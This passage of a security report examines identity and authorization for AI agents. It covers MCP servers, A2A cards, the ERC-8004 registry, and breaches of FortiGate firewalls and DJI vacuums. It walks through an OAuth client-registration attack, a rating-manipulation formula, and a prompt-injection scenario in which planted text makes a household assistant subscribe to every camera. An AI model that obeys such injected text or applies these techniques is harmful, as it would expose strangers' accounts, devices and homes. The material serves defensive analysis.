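| The value that ties a login to its request is missing or predictable | 3 |

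These counts add up to 335, but the team reports 325 flaws in total, so at least one figure is slightly wrong. The difference is too small to matter here. The team's detection program raised 379 alerts, and a manual check confirmed 325 (86%).

An attacker can exploit the most common flaw like this:

1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives their own web address as the place to send login results. The server asks for no proof of identity and issues a genuine client ID.
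2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real login page, with that client ID in it.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The server sends the one-time code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can then act as the victim.

The victim proves their identity correctly in step 3, but nobody checks whose program is requesting access. One server with this flaw gave AI coding tools access to error reports from companies' applications. Zhou and colleagues did not take over any real accounts, and they reported the problems to the owners. Nine of the flaws they found now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of those are of this kind.

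PKCE doesn't prevent this attack. With PKCE, the client invents a random value *v*, sends the hash *c* = H(*v*) at the start of the login, and reveals *v* when it exchanges the code for a token. Someone who intercepts another person's code can't exchange it without knowing *v*. In this attack, the attacker starts the login and therefore chooses *v*.

A server that has to accept unknown clients can use a newer method, the preferred one in MCP since November 2025. The client's ID is the web address of a file, published by its developer, that lists the permitted return addresses. An attacker can still publish such a file, but only under a domain the attacker controls, so the approval page can show the victim that domain.

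B's authorization server can keep a list with the exact name of A's agent and reject every other program at step 1. A's agent also has a private key, unlike most of the programs in this study, which run on users' own computers and can't keep a permanent secret. B can therefore require the agent to use PKCE and to sign the request that exchanges the code.

### A second scan, and servers that vanish

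*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) went beyond checking logins and tested how MCP servers behave. Padilla, an independent security researcher, wrote two programs for this. Petrel searches eleven sources for possible servers, including public certificate logs, software package registries and the internet search engines that Zhou and colleagues used. Corvus then connects to each server and tries harmless versions of known attacks. Four searches between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Corvus tested 414 of them.

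Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. Some of those used fixed keys or tokens, so fewer than 91.8% were open to anyone. Only one of the four searches counted fully open servers, and it found 106 among 464 (23%). The 91.8% is probably also too high for MCP servers in general, because Petrel left out servers that answered its first message with an authentication error, which are likely to be among the best protected. The scan by Zhou and colleagues included more of these servers, and 69.55% of all the servers it covered had no OAuth.

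The two scans therefore also differ on the share of open servers, with 23% in one and 40.55% in the other. They used different sources and tests, so both figures are rough. Roughly a fifth to two fifths of the public servers that these methods can find seem to let anyone in.

Across the 640 open servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that run operating system commands for callers who present no credential. Padilla identified the tools from their names, such as `run_command`, and their descriptions, so some may be less powerful than they look. If B had such a tool on the machine that stores the key for `controller-b`, a stranger could use it to read the key and log in to B's routers.

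Tools can also expose a server's own identity. One server had a tool that fetched any web address a caller supplied. Padilla pointed it at the internal address where Amazon's cloud gives programs their credentials, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. This is weaker evidence than Padilla claims that an outsider could reach the credentials, because Padilla didn't read the reply and a timeout might cause the same delay. The owner has since limited the tool to approved addresses.

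Of the 464 servers that Petrel confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some may only have been offline briefly, but Padilla thinks that many are experiments or temporary copies that developers start and delete. The servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared less often, with nine of 41 (22%) gone.

This turnover also makes it hard to block a dangerous server by its network address, because the server can return at a new address with the same flaw.

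Padilla blames defaults more than careless developers. A developer can create a web-based MCP server with a single command, and it has no authentication unless they add it. Hosting platforms then immediately give it a public address. Padilla compares this to the early years of Elasticsearch and Redis, two data stores that also accepted connections from anyone by default. He recommends that MCP software require OAuth unless the developer turns it off. This recommendation seems right, and it would help more than advice to developers, since many never look at the security settings of a weekend project.

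One person, Padilla, produced all of these results and also did the manual checking. By the time of publication, Padilla had reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' developers and made 19 of them public, so other people can check only some of the findings so far.

### Public Agent Cards are rare

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, whose SecCard program screens Agent Cards for manipulation, ran the equivalent scan for A2A. They requested an Agent Card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in a March 2026 web index and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

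Two people independently read all 310 cards and disagreed on ten, each time over whether the card was harmless or suspicious. After discussing those ten, they classed 282 of the 310 cards as harmless, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

These labels describe the text of the cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many cards had a signature or how many agents required callers to log in. A2A makes both optional, so the numbers are probably low, but no measurement confirms this. The 310 cards would be a good place to start measuring, because anyone with the files could count both in an afternoon.

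The total is also probably too low. The team counted a card only if it had all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, and many organisations still publish older layouts. The search covered registered domains such as `example.com`, so it would miss a card at `agents.example.com`. It would also miss every card that two partners exchange directly, as A and B do. Even so, with only 310 cards found, it seems that few companies were offering agents to strangers over A2A in early 2026.

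### 173,000 registered agents, most of them empty

A much larger number comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain so that strangers can look them up and rate them. Each agent gets an ID number and a token that belongs to its owner's account. The registry opened on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

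| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description of the agent | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The third row works out to roughly 12,000 of 173,473 agents, or 7%, and some of these may not work. Xiong and colleagues call the services "live" in their abstract, but the percentages count services that an agent's description lists, whether or not anything answers at the address. Many of the other agents were registered in bulk. On Ethereum, 48% of the agents were registered in batches of up to 182, and 1% of the accounts own 58.5% of the agents.

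Checking who owns an entry is the part that works. Only the holder of the account's private key can change an agent's entry, so A could show B that it controls a particular registration. Like a decentralised identifier without a credential from an issuer B trusts, this proves little about A. The owner can also sell the token, and because the ratings stay attached to the agent's number, a buyer can get a good record that somebody else earned.

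The ratings don't fill the gap either. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can open another account and rate from there. The ratings also have no common scale. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some people used 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100.

One false rating can be enough. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* by submitting the value

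*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average down to zero with a single rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9), and the registry accepts negative values far larger than that. The median cost of a rating was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

ERC-8004's designers warn against averaging all ratings and expect users to choose which reviewers to count. But B would then need its own list of trusted reviewers, and it could ask them about A directly. The standard also defines a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, which might have been more useful to B, but it wasn't running on any of the three chains during the study.

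### Few figures exist for network and IoT agents

None of these four studies gives a separate figure for agents that manage networks or IoT devices. The overall percentages are a poor substitute because FOFA and Shodan list machines visible from the public internet, while operators normally keep their controllers on private management networks.

That could make the true situation better or worse than the scans suggest. An attacker can't easily reach a private server, but engineers who trust their internal network may not bother with authentication. Cisco's server for Catalyst Center, for example, accepts agents without a credential in its standard local setup. An intruder who got onto the management network could then use every tool on such a server.

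An operator can measure this with the method that Zhou and colleagues used. B's engineers could send the opening message of an MCP session to every address on the management network and list the servers that reply without asking for a credential. At 100 addresses a second, scanning 65,536 addresses takes about 11 minutes for each port. Such servers come and go quickly, so the scan is worth repeating often.

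### More than 600 firewalls with weak passwords

The first of the two device incidents comes from AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report by Amazon's security team. FortiGate is a range of firewalls that companies place between their own networks and the internet. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, broke into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. The attack went as follows:

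1. The attacker's programs searched the internet for FortiGate management pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them.
2. Where a password worked, the attacker downloaded the firewall's whole configuration. This contained administrators' credentials, recoverable passwords for remote workers, and a map of the internal network.
3. Scripts that the attacker had written with AI help decrypted and sorted these files.
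4. The attacker used the stolen passwords to enter the companies' internal networks. In the confirmed cases, they copied the complete database of user credentials, and they also went after backup servers, which is often a step towards ransomware.

Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls' software. Its team learned much about the operation from plans, scripts and victims' data that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server.

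The attacker used at least two commercial language models to write tools and plan attacks. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. The plans were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when something unexpected happened. The attacker mostly failed against systems with up-to-date software or closed ports, and moved on to easier targets.

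AWS concludes that AI let an unskilled attacker work at a scale that once needed a larger team. That is plausible for the scripts and the planning, but the first step, trying common passwords on exposed login pages, would probably have worked without a language model. AWS doesn't report how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the share with weak passwords is unknown.

The firewalls accepted a password without a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and let anyone on the internet reach the management page. Fixing either problem would have stopped most of these break-ins at step 1.

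Names and certificates for AI agents would not have helped on their own. The language models worked for the attacker, who logged in as an ordinary administrator, and a firewall accepts the right password whether a person or an agent types it. The attacker would have had no password to guess if the management page had accepted only mutual TLS, or SSH certificates that expire within minutes. The owner would have had to turn off passwords for people as well as agents, because otherwise an attacker could still guess a person's password.

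At companies that do use network agents, an administrator who turns on a second factor may exempt the agent's account, because an agent can't type in a code from somebody's phone. That leaves an account with powerful rights protected only by a password, which is what this attacker was looking for. A private key in a security chip solves the problem without an exemption.

The attack also shows that read-only access can be dangerous. The attacker got from the firewall to the internal network by reading a configuration file, without changing any settings.

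### One owner's token for 7,000 vacuum cleaners

The second incident involved a genuine credential rather than a guessed password. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token meant to prove ownership of that one device. The servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

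According to DroneXL (2026), the assistant was Claude Code, and the servers gave access to live camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of strangers' homes. TechSpot reports that about 6,700 vacuums and several thousand portable power stations used the same servers, for a total of more than 10,000 devices. Azdoufal reported the problem instead of exploiting it.

DroneXL traces the fault to DJI's message broker. Many IoT devices use a protocol called MQTT. Each device publishes its messages under a "topic", and a central server, the broker, passes them to that topic's subscribers. Suppose a vacuum with serial number 1234 publishes its pictures under `vacuum/1234/camera`. MQTT allows wildcards, so a program can subscribe to `vacuum/+/camera` and receive the pictures from every vacuum. DJI's broker checked that a subscriber had a valid token, but not which topics it was entitled to read.

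Before accepting a subscription, the broker should have run a short check that looked up which devices belong to the token's owner and refused any topic that covers other devices. For Azdoufal, the lookup would have returned one serial number.

DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* describes the fault as a "backend validation issue" in its Home app, which fits this explanation but is less specific. The company says its staff found the fault during a routine review in late January, and that two outside researchers then reported it through its bug bounty programme. DroneDJ (2026) notes that this timeline differs slightly from earlier reports, but the disagreement is about who found the fault first and doesn't affect the explanation.

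Verifying agent identity would not have prevented this either. Azdoufal had a real account, a real device and a real token, so every authentication check passed correctly. Requiring proof of possession wouldn't have changed that, since Azdoufal was entitled to hold the credential. DJI could have refused programs other than its own app, but an owner who extracted the token from the app could probably have imitated the app too.

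Better records might have limited the damage. One account that suddenly reads from thousands of vacuums stands out in any log, and DJI could have set an alarm for accounts that access more than, say, 20 devices. Such an alarm requires knowing only the account's name, not what kind of program is using it.

AI agents make this sort of fault more dangerous. If a household connects an assistant to its vacuum with the owner's token, the assistant can reach whatever the token can reach. An attacker could then plant text in the assistant's input instructing it to subscribe to every camera, without having to reverse-engineer anything.

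B could make the same mistake with bandwidth reservations. Suppose its MCP server checks that A's token is valid and has the scope `reservation:read-own`, but doesn't check that the reservation's owner matches the name in the token. A's agent could then read operator C's reservations by trying different reservation numbers. B can catch this before going live by having A's agent request someone else's reservation during the connection test and confirming that the server refuses.

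## Who is writing the rules, and what do they disagree about?

Most of the faults in these scans and incidents had well-known fixes that the owners hadn't applied. Several organisations are now setting out what an agent's owner should do, but most can only recommend it. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, standards can define how an agent authenticates itself and what evidence it must leave, but governments decide who has to comply and what the penalties are.

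| Who | What exists in December 2026 | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A concept paper, a summary of comments on it and a blog post | Nobody |
| IETF | Drafts, including AIMS | Nobody, even once they are finished |
| ITU, the UN's telecoms agency | A focus group that prepares material for standards | Nobody |
| Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies | Joint guidance on agentic AI | Nobody |
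| 3GPP, ETSI, TM Forum | Telecoms specifications, few of them about AI agents | Companies that accept them by contract or by law |
| UK | Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 | Public telecoms operators |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of connected products |

AIMS is voluntary, but if A and B name a version of it in their contract, each can hold the other to that version.

### NIST starts from existing standards

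The NIST concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026 was open for comment until 2 April. It consists mostly of questions and sets no requirements. NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and whether it should depend on particular hardware or a particular organisation. It also asked how an owner can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can predict what that will be. Another question was how to limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded, which suggests NIST doesn't expect prevention to be enough.

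Besides OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, the paper lists some less obvious candidates, including SCIM, a standard for automatically creating, updating and deleting accounts across many systems. SCIM might help with retiring agents, which AIMS covers in little detail.

About 650 people and organisations replied to NIST by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said at a conference that standards are normally much more mature when NIST begins such a project. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and decided that the project will cover consumer agents as well as those inside companies.

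NIST's August post argues that today's standards are the foundation for agent security, and that many agent projects are repeating old mistakes. One of these is asking people to approve too many requests. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person gives in, and an agent that asks constantly trains its user to click "allow". This is another reason for B to ask its engineer only about large reservations.

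The NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, next plans to publish a second post, on design principles, and a draft project description. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says that the centre now takes comments on a rolling basis. (The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper wrote "AI".) If the project goes ahead, engineers will build an example from commercial products in NIST's laboratory and publish a guide to it. In February, NIST suggested use cases in office work, security and software development. None of these covers two operators negotiating over routers, so a network engineer would probably have to adapt the guide.

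### AIMS and the other IETF drafts

After a working group adopts a draft, it revises the text and sends it out for final comments. A steering group then decides whether to publish the draft as an RFC. AIMS is still being revised, so the WIMSE group can change any part of it.

The standards that AIMS builds on aren't finished either. No WIMSE document has become an RFC, although the group's architecture draft has had eight revisions since April 2024, according to API Evangelist. A chair warned at a June meeting that the group had to finish several documents before the steering group would let it take on more (IETF, 2026). The OAuth group is also reconsidering some of its assumptions. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes a series of meetings on this in September and October, and notes that discussing a proposal doesn't mean accepting it.

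Engineers from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Alibaba and Cisco want a further group, to standardise how agents keep track of a shared task across companies. At a session in Vienna in July, the audience voted by show of hands. The result, from IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), isn't binding:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
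| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

People wanted a group but not the one proposed, and about three times as many were willing to write documents as were willing to write code. One speaker, Naveed Ihsanullah, pointed out that credentials expire, but an audit is worthwhile only if it can establish who was responsible for the agent. If B investigates a reservation a year later, it will find a certificate that lasted an hour, and it won't be able to tell which team owned `network-agent` at the time unless A kept a record.

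A separate proposal deals with such investigations. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026), who works at Ericsson, asked the IETF in May for a session on linking audit records across companies. Pam Dingle of Microsoft is one of the two other proponents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, but the topic got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF uses such sessions to gauge whether there is enough support for a working group, not to produce standards.

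The design is in Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Every participant keeps its own records, and a shared trace number travels with the request. For A's reservation it would work roughly like this:

1. A's ordering system records that customer 417 ordered 200 megabits, and creates the trace number.
2. A's agent records its request to B, with the same trace number and the authority it acted under.
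3. B's agent and MCP server record what they decided and what they changed.
4. If there is a dispute, an auditor collects all the records with that number and puts them in order.

If the value is 200 in step 1 and 2,000 in step 2, the error arose at A. If it is 200 in both steps but 2,000 in B's record, the error arose at B. This comparison can locate an error only after the event, because the draft does not cover blocking bad requests.

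The records also need protection from the agents that write them. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest an independent log that issues receipts, so that nobody can later deny that a record existed. Two agents can instead send their records to each other over their existing connection. Their draft describes this as weaker than an independent store, but it seems good enough for A and B, because each would hold the other's signed records from the time of the request and neither could secretly change its own.

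### What governments and the ITU advise

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have issued joint guidance on agentic AI. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity and tightly limited privileges, with strong authentication and continuous verification. It warns that a compromised agent with too many permissions could approve payments or change contracts while its entries in the audit log look legitimate.

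B's routers would fall short of this advice for as long as every agent's change reaches them as `controller-b`.

The ITU began later but has the support of more governments. Its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA) started on 9 July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments and more than 400 participants, according to Biometric Update. The group can't issue standards and passes its reports to other bodies, mainly the ITU's Study Group 17, which is responsible for X.509, the certificate format that TLS uses. Study Group 17's own list of work items on agents has grown from eight to 25 in a year. FG-TIDA first met in person in Paris on 30 November and 1 December, and its next meeting is in Geneva in January 2027.

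The World Bank works with the ITU on this because it advises governments on digital identity systems. Between "strong" and "to be built", Marie Eichholtzer's November assessment of these systems also contains two intermediate ratings:

| What a service needs to establish | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who the person approving the action is | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent acts | Partial |
| That a person may represent a company | Weak |
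| That the action is within the agent's authority | To be built |

These are one specialist's judgements about public services, not measurements. The "weak" rating still matters to operators, because B has to know that whoever signed the agreement for A had the authority to sign it, and administrative records are often the only evidence of that. Finland has gone further with Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, which lets an online service check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation.

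Eichholtzer advises governments to start before the standards are ready by testing a single transaction from the grant of authority to its withdrawal. Operators could test one small reservation the same way.

### Rules for the networks and the devices

3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, already has rules for how software authenticates other software. Under its 5G security specification, TS 33.501, programs in an operator's core network identify themselves over mutual TLS, and a central register gives them OAuth tokens for the services they may call. Signalling traffic between operators passes through a security gateway on each side. A mobile operator's engineers will find much of AIMS familiar. But the specification covers network functions with fixed jobs, so it doesn't provide for an agent that acts for a particular customer. 3GPP is studying AI agents as part of 6G,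 whose first finished specifications are some years away.

*The zero trust security layer for AI agents* (Daniels, 2026) summarises a panel that included Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee on securing AI at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. The four panellists argued that identity checks, behavioural monitoring and short-lived "trust contracts" should replace static defences, and that extending this to trillions of network entities would be a massive task. These are their views, not an ETSI standard. TM Forum has contributed mostly trials and guidance, such as the access management project by Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, and its members choose whether to adopt its specifications.

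Operators have stricter obligations under national law. The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act imposes security duties on operators of public telecoms networks, and regulations under it require multi-factor authentication for accounts that can change security-critical functions. A UK operator that exempts its agent's account because the agent has no phone could therefore be breaking the law.

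For devices, the most important law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, which covers nearly all connected products sold in the EU, including software. It requires products to have a secure default configuration and to prevent unauthorised access, by means such as authentication and access management, but it doesn't specify how to identify an AI agent. Manufacturers face fines for the most serious breaches of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

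Since 11 September 2026, the regulation has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Its requirements for the products themselves apply from 11 December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt from those requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, so B's existing routers could remain exempt for many years.

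The Act also covers a manufacturer's own online services if the product needs them to work. DJI's message broker would probably count, since the vacuum's remote functions depend on it. Letting one owner view the cameras of 7,000 others would be hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent unauthorised access.

The Act lists routers and network management systems as "important" products. Their makers can assess their own compliance if they follow approved European standards, some of which ETSI is drafting. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. An MCP server that a vendor supplies for managing routers could fall into this category, and it would be hard to defend one that lets agents connect without a credential by default. The Act applies to products that companies place on the market, so if B writes a network agent for its own use, the router has to meet the Act's requirements but the agent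 doesn't.

### Extend existing standards or build new ones?

Most people who answered NIST want to extend existing standards. Galluzzo described the community as divided between evolution and revolution, with more people favoring evolution. Jeff Lombardo, who works at AWS and co-wrote AIMS, argues for evolution in the IDPro article. He says engineers have spent two decades testing and deploying OAuth and similar standards, while many of the new proposals for agents reinvent basic parts such as token formats. Even The Digital Chamber, a trade association for the blockchain industry, urged NIST to extend mature protocols rather than replace them.

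Lombardo's best evidence is a set of small drafts that each fill one gap. WISE (Workload Identity Security Events) would let A notify its partners automatically when it withdraws an agent's credential, so B wouldn't depend on a phone call. Another draft lets the service that protects a resource require human approval partway through a task. For example, B's MCP server could issue a signed challenge for a 2,000-megabit reservation and wait until B's authorization server had obtained an engineer's approval before acting.

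The opposing side argues that agents break assumptions built into the old designs. Kantara, an industry group for digital identity, had intended to extend its risk framework for people's credentials to cover agents but ended up writing a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Agents have no fixed location, can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and are easy to copy. Their abilities can also change while their permissions stay the same, which Kantara calls "identity drift".

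That is good evidence for a new list of risks but weaker evidence for new protocols, since short-lived certificates already deal with several of the items on it. A more specific objection comes from IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft about authority that passes through several organisations. Suppose B has to buy part of A's capacity from operator D. If *S*₀ is what A's customer authorised, *S*₁ what A passed to B, and *S*₂ what B passed to D, then D would like to confirm that

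*S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

so that nobody has added to the authority on the way. With ordinary OAuth tokens, D sees *S*₂ and has to trust that each server along the chain narrowed it correctly. The draft argues that D should be able to verify every step from the authority it receives, without relying on the issuers' policies.

A reader from the company Hushmesh argues in a comment under NIST's August post that B's trust in A's agent also depends on A's administrators, key storage and hosting companies, and that these dependencies accumulate as more organisations join a task. As a rough illustration, if each of five organisations had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%. Hushmesh wants an architecture that makes all these dependencies verifiable. It has been developing one for several years, so it has an interest in the answer.

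Two operators with a contract can manage with extensions, because each can check the other directly. The case for a new format is much stronger when three or more organisations handle one request and the last has no agreement with the first. Even then, another small addition to OAuth may be enough. A new format also wouldn't resolve an objection from a reader of the same post, that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

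### One issuer or many?

A central list of approved agents is easy to understand and enforce. The World Bank recommends that government services accept only verifiable agents and keep a register of trusted ones. If a registered agent misbehaves, removing its entry shuts it out everywhere.

The argument against a central list is that whoever runs it gains a lot of power and information. In Biometric Update's *Indicio*, Indicio, a company that builds credential systems, gives the example of a traveller called Sarah. If an airline checks a central list whenever Sarah's agent makes a booking, the list's operator sees every booking, can charge for every check, and takes the agent offline whenever its service fails. Advocates of individual control have a broader complaint. In *Best summary of agentic identity I've seen*, an April 2026 message to a W3C mailing list, one of them objects that OAuth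 designs favour institutions and says they have fought this for more than a decade.

Availability matters most for networks. A list that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, possibly during the outage that B's agents are trying to repair. A's agent could instead present a signed statement, valid for an hour, that it is still approved. B could check the statement offline, and the list's operator would see that A renews it but not which partners A deals with. However, a removed agent could keep working for up to an hour.

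A and B avoid the problem by exchanging SPIFFE bundles. The argument applies more strongly to device makers, who would have to convince thousands of customers that their issuer is sound.

### Does B need to know who is behind the agent?

The main argument for identifying both the agent and its user is that it helps establish who is accountable. According to Kotz's summary of their comments to NIST, two coalitions of cybersecurity and identity companies said that organisations must be able to reconstruct a failure and assign responsibility for it. This requires durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did.

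Cloudflare, which protects websites, explains the problem of shared agents with the example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client tries to guess a bank password through Ezra, the bank can only ban Ezra, and the other three lose access too. Under a framework that Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed in November 2026, users would disclose more or less about themselves depending on what a site needs, and a site could hold one user responsible without blocking everyone who uses the same agent (Biometric Update, *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*). Both companies sell related services, and the proposal's working group is still seeking members.

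Flanagan argues against requiring agents to reveal whom they act for, because a service can establish that an agent has the authority to act without learning who granted it. In Flanagan's example, an agent looks for a flight that accommodates its user's medical condition, stays within a budget and gets the user to a job interview without the current employer finding out. An ordinary web tracker would record visits to several airline sites. Someone who could link the agent's requests to each other and to a person would learn about that person's medical condition, finances and job search.

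Identifying an agent doesn't have to reveal its user, but a fixed key that the agent shows everywhere makes linking easy. A common way to avoid this is to give every service a different pseudonym for the same person. A's authorization server could compute

*p* = HMAC(*k*, customer ‖ service)

where HMAC is a hash that nobody can calculate without the secret key *k*. B would see the same *p* each time customer 417 places an order, so it could limit or block that customer. Operator C would see a different value, and the two companies couldn't match their records by comparing them. A holds *k* and its own customer list, so it could still identify the customer if a court asked. OpenID Connect already offers pseudonyms of this kind. They don't help if the rest of the request gives the customer away, for instance because only one firm has an office at the address where the connection ends.

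The privacy objection is much weaker for network equipment than for personal agents. A's agent represents a company that B already has a contract with, so naming it reveals little. Anonymous requests are also riskier, since a wrong reservation can cut off other customers. B should therefore insist on knowing which agent is calling and which operator is responsible for it, but it can accept a pseudonym for the customer.

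The objection is stronger where equipment sits in people's homes or records what staff do. An agent that reads a household's electricity meter every half hour can tell when people get up and when they are away. The utility has to know which meter it is billing, but a company that only forecasts demand for a district can use totals. The logs that help B trace a change also show which engineers were working and when, so B should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

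A device that moves between owners and shows its factory certificate to every network reveals the same serial number to all of them. It can avoid this by using its owner's certificate, the LDevID, for everything after it first joins. The manufacturer may still learn from its own log of BRSKI claims which network the device joined.
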